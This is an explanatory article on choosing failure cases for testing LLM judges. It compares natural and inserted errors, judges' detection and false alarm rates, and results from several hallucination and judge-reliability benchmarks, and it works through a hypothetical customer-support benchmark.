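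In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses as one group. A version that divides the responses into groups reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. This version estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates within each group, then averages the groups' failure rates, weighted by group size. It groups responses by the judge's confidence, which is available for every response. Grouping by error type would match the formula for the detection rate more closely, but nobody knows an error's type until someone has found the error.

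## Choosing failure cases for a given use

The right failure cases depend on what a developer wants to learn about the judge or the model it grades. Four common uses need different sets:

| Use | Failure cases needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often a deployed model fails | Those in a random sample of its outputs | Their number and difficulty must match real traffic |
| Choosing between judges | Natural failures of the models to be judged, with good responses | Judges can rank differently on other errors |
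| Checking a judge after a prompt change | A fixed set of any origin | Only changes in the verdicts matter |
| Testing for rare or harmful failures | Inserted errors, with the original responses | Natural cases are too scarce |

### Estimating how often a model fails

If a model fails in 0.5% of its outputs, finding 100 natural failures takes a random sample of about 100 / 0.005 = 20,000 outputs. Even 100 failures measure a judge only roughly. If the judge catches 90 of them, the 95% margin of error on its detection rate is

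$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}\approx 0.059,$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many failures, and so 80,000 outputs.

A judge saves less labelling here than one might expect, because someone has to measure its error rates first. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected failure rate. With θ as the failure rate, *d* as the detection rate, *f* as the false alarm rate and *q* as the share of outputs flagged, the standard error is approximately

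$$\frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2 d(1-d)}{m_{\text{bad}}}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_{\text{good}}}}.$$

*n* is the number of responses that only the judge has graded, and the two *m*'s are the numbers of bad and good responses that people have labelled. When θ is 0.005, the term for bad responses almost vanishes and the false alarm rate matters most. Suppose *d* is 90%, *f* is 2% and the judge can grade unlimited responses. A standard error of 0.1 percentage points then requires about 25,000 labelled good responses. Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling a random sample of about 5,000 responses.

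The judge is more useful for finding failures. If 100 of 20,000 outputs were bad, it would flag about 90 of them, along with 398 good ones, so people could find about 90 failures by reading 488 outputs. But they couldn't use these 90 to measure the judge's detection rate, because the judge selected them.

### The cost of labelling and of construction

Experts took about two and a half minutes to label each programming comment that Jain and colleagues collected. At that pace, one person would need more than 800 hours to label 20,000 outputs. Difficult material also needs several readers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual trained annotators were right only about 77% of the time on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on reference documents. The researchers collected up to six labels for each answer.

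Construction takes far less time per failure. Suppose a model drafts 150 inserted errors and a third are unusable, about the share that RankJudge's checker rejected. Two people reading every draft at the same pace would need 12.5 hours to obtain 100 cases. Someone also has to write the instructions and sometimes build a test environment, as Ghafouri did to get real replies to altered database queries. However, the 800 hours also yield the failure rate and thousands of confirmed good responses.

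Developers can find natural failures with less effort by searching where failures are likely. Chen and colleagues first kept questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, and failures make up about 35% of the finished collection. With this kind of selection, the share of failures no longer reflects how often they occur naturally.

### Choosing between judges

A developer choosing a judge should test every candidate on the same set of natural failures and good responses, taken from the models the judge will grade. Failures need not be as common in the set as they are in real use, as long as the developer reports the detection and false alarm rates separately.

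Chen and colleagues compared a prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a small Mistral model that they fine-tuned separately for each benchmark. HaluEval's failures are synthetic, and those in the other benchmarks are natural. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Benchmark | Claude: detection (%) | Claude: false alarms (%) | Mistral: detection (%) | Mistral: false alarms (%) |
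|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 87 | 24 | 99 | Below 1 |
| RAGTruth | 86 | 20 | 70 | 9 |
| TRIVIA+ | 82 | 29 | 77 | 30 |

A developer who relied on HaluEval would clearly choose Mistral. On TRIVIA+, Claude catches somewhat more failures than Mistral, with about the same number of false alarms. On RAGTruth, the choice depends on whether missed failures or false alarms do more harm.

Chen and colleagues conclude that synthetic hallucinations are easier to detect. That fits the results for the fine-tuned model, which could learn how HaluEval's false answers differ in style from its true ones, but it fits Claude's results less well. Claude's F1 falls from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, mainly because about half of HaluEval's answers are false, compared with fewer than a fifth in RAGTruth's test set. Its detection rate hardly changes, and its false alarm rate is slightly lower on RAGTruth.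 On a fourth benchmark, Dolly, which has only 100 natural cases, Claude caught just 66% of the failures, so results also vary considerably between benchmarks with natural failures.

### Checking a judge after a prompt change

A developer who rewords a judge's prompt wants to know which verdicts have changed. Synthetic cases work well for this because the developer can test both prompts on the same errors, even if those errors are rare in real use. The developer should compare verdicts case by case. If the judge catches 90 of 100 failures with each prompt, it may still miss eight with the new prompt that it caught with the old one.

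Fiedler notes that practitioners' guides already recommend rerunning the judge on the same human-labelled data when the judge changes. The labels remain valid because they describe the responses, but the developer has to measure the judge's error rates again.

Two tools from 2026 automate controlled tests of this kind. In March, the research organisation RAND published the first, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). It uses a model to rewrite responses from an existing benchmark. Some edits reverse the correct verdict, for example by making a harmless response harmful. Others change only the layout, wording or length, so the verdict should stay the same. A second model checks the edits, and people can accept, correct or reject them before the judges see them.

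Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. On HarmBench, which concerns harmful content, the judges averaged 72% on paraphrased responses but only 50% to 62% on three kinds of layout change. On FORTRESS, a test of security risks, the judges did better on layout changes than on paraphrases. On AgentHarm, where the edits inserted violations into records of an AI agent's actions, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 and the other three judges caught 14 each.

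These results are preliminary. Each benchmark contributed only 10 to 16 responses or records, so a single verdict shifts a score by 6 to 10 points. The scores measure agreement with the expected label, so a judge that fails after a layout change may also have misjudged the original.

MAWILE, a tool from Megagon Labs, deals with the second problem by first having the judge grade every unchanged item several times, which shows how often its verdicts vary on their own (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, *MAWILE*, 2026). A planning model then proposes edits from a catalogue of 16 harmless and 7 damaging kinds, which the developer can change. Some edits apply to the response or the user's request, and others to the judge's prompt and scoring criteria. Another model checks the edits where necessary, and the judge grades the edited versions.

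In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 MT-Bench items from 1 to 10. Reordering the scoring criteria changed 15.9% of its scores by more than one point, including one that fell from 9.5 to 2.0. When nothing in the test was changed, 4.0% of scores still shifted by more than one point.

Hassell and colleagues also had two models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, make the same kinds of damaging edit to solutions of grade-school mathematics problems:

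| Judge | Accuracy on original solutions (%) | Detects Qwen's edits (%) | Detects Kimi's edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97 | 41.1 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The judges missed many damaging edits even though they were highly accurate on the original solutions. Some of the misses may be defensible, since an edit can make a solution less complete without making it incorrect. Across these results and those for MT-Bench, changing the model that wrote the edits changed the detection rate by an average of 7.5 points. A developer comparing prompt versions should use the same edited cases for each, because new cases could change the score more than the prompt does.

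Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that MAWILE measures "judge sensitivity, not necessarily judge correctness". Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days but its judge assumes 60. The judge could ignore every harmless edit, lower its score for every damaging one, and still approve replies that promise a refund on day 45. Only cases with correct labels would expose the mistake, so a set of cases for checking prompt changes should include some human-labelled responses.

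### Failures too rare or harmful to collect

Developers who can't wait for a failure to happen have to construct it. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024), from the travel company Expedia, offers the best defence of doing so. It tested whether judges could tell if summaries and property descriptions were faithful to their sources. The production data contained only faithful text, so GPT-4o wrote the unfaithful versions.

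Jing and colleagues agree that natural failures, which they call "organic", are more valuable. But they argue that a well-designed system produces few of them early in its development. This is no reason to skip the evaluation, they say, since programmers routinely write test cases for situations that have not yet occurred.

They also argue that errors written for a specific task can be subtle. Their instructions asked for mistakes a model might make by confusing numbers, such as writing "two bedrooms" for a property with three bedrooms and two bathrooms. In a customer support summary, the original sentence said a card charge still being processed would be dropped automatically. The altered sentence said it would not, and GPT-4 gave it the highest score for faithfulness. Other inserted errors were absurd, such as comparing a satisfied customer to the primatologist Jane Goodall.

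The main objection, which Jing and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody knows whether the synthetic errors match the distribution of real ones. Synthetic errors are still useful for finding weaknesses before launch. GPT-4's mistake about the card charge, for example, is evidence of a weakness with negation, however rare such errors are in practice. But synthetic errors are not suitable for estimating a failure rate, because the share of inserted errors that GPT-4 misses is weak evidence of the share of real errors it would miss.

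Chen and colleagues add that inserted errors give only an "illusion" of control over the labels, since insertions can fail and originals can already contain errors. Checking both versions by hand reduces the savings.

Developers can also make the errors resemble those they expect in production. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) have people describe the relevant error patterns, while a model summarises the style of good responses for the error writer to imitate. The style instructions brought the false responses 7% to 12% closer to the good ones on the paper's measures of text similarity. The method still depends on people knowing which errors to describe.

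When a benchmark has few dangerous failures, a judge can catch all of them and still have a substantial miss rate. Five of Ghafouri's six clinical judges caught all nine tenfold overdoses, but a judge that misses 28% of such errors would have a 5% chance of doing the same. Harmful cases can also be hard to write. People had to correct 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records with inserted violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety restrictions interfered with the writing.

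False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of her strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. In her tests, a majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the inserted errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%.

### A mixed benchmark for customer support

Most developers have several of these uses in mind, so they need a benchmark with several parts. The invented example below has the same three parts as the OptArgus benchmark for optimisation problems: clean responses, natural failures and inserted errors.

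Suppose a shop's AI agent answers customers and can cancel orders, and about 4% of its conversations contain a failure. The developers draw 2,500 conversations at random and have people label each one, which yields about 100 natural failures and 2,400 clean conversations. This sample gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, 4% with a margin of about 0.8 points. It also lets the developers estimate the judge's detection and false alarm rates.

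The sample contains few or no examples of the failures that worry the developers most, such as revealing another customer's details or reporting a cancellation that the agent never made. They therefore insert each of these errors into 60 clean conversations. To test realism, they also insert a common error, a wrong amount or date. Before calculating scores, they read 15 to 20 cases of each type, as Ballı recommends.

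The judge needs to see the agent's actions as well as its reply, as in Ghafouri's tests. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports the same for a simulated support desk. When an inserted error left the reply unchanged, a judge given only the request and the reply could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faulty runs and none of the correct ones.

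The developers report each part separately:

| Part | Cases | Flagged | Rate, with 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 2,400 | 72 | 3 (2–4) |
| Natural failures | 100 | 78 | 78 (69–85) |
| Inserted: another customer's details | 60 | 60 | 100 (94–100) |
| Inserted: cancellation never made | 60 | 45 | 75 (63–84) |
| Inserted: wrong amount or date | 60 | 55 | 92 (82–96) |

To correct a failure rate estimated from the judge's verdicts, the developers should use the 78% detection rate on natural failures. Pooling all the failures would give 85%, which describes neither real traffic nor any one type of error. If their later traffic has a different mix of errors, they can reweight the natural results by type. The results on inserted errors show that they need another safeguard for cancellations, perhaps a script that compares the agent's reply with the order database.

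### Testing whether inserted errors are realistic

Wrong amounts and dates appear among both the natural and the inserted failures, so the developers can compare the judge's detection rates on the two. Suppose the judge caught 30 of the 40 natural errors of this type (75%) and 92% of the inserted ones. The difference is 17 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32. The inserted errors are probably easier to catch, so the detection rates for the two rare types may also be too high.

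Comparing overall detection rates could have hidden such a difference, as it did in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark that asked models whether references were genuine. Most of the false references in its main test set were altered versions of real ones. *HALLMARK* also tested the models on 169 false references that ChatGPT had produced in literature reviews.

| False references | GPT-5.1, main set (%) | GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's own errors (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, main set (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT's own errors (%) |
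|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 84 | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Real paper, wrong authors | 45 | 25 | 82 | 18 |

GPT-5.1's overall rates are almost identical because 139 of ChatGPT's 169 errors were entirely invented papers, which GPT-5.1 usually caught. Both models did worse on ChatGPT's references with wrong authors than on those in the main set. There were only 12 natural cases of this type, but Claude's drop is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The errors' origin may not be the only cause, since the main set covers machine learning papers and ChatGPT's references come from many fields.

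Even failure cases with the same label can contain different numbers of errors. Among the false references that Kim and colleagues could check, 79% of those found in published papers had more than one faulty field, compared with 13% of those made by altering a real reference. Claude was better at catching references with several faulty fields. A fair comparison of natural and synthetic cases should therefore match the number of errors per case as well as their type.

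A small sample can also make synthetic cases seem more realistic than they are. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared how well models handled 27 natural and 282 synthetic conflicts between documents. It reports "statistical equivalence" on its two main measures, with confidence intervals for the difference within ±0.2 on scores where 1 is perfect. That limit would allow a difference of almost 20 percentage points.

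More synthetic cases would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 27 natural ones. At a detection rate of about 90%, estimating the difference in detection rates to within 5 points requires roughly 280 cases of each origin. Few developers will have that many natural examples of a rare failure, but any developer can save every confirmed incident, compare it with the inserted cases of the same type, and rewrite those cases if the judge keeps missing the natural ones.
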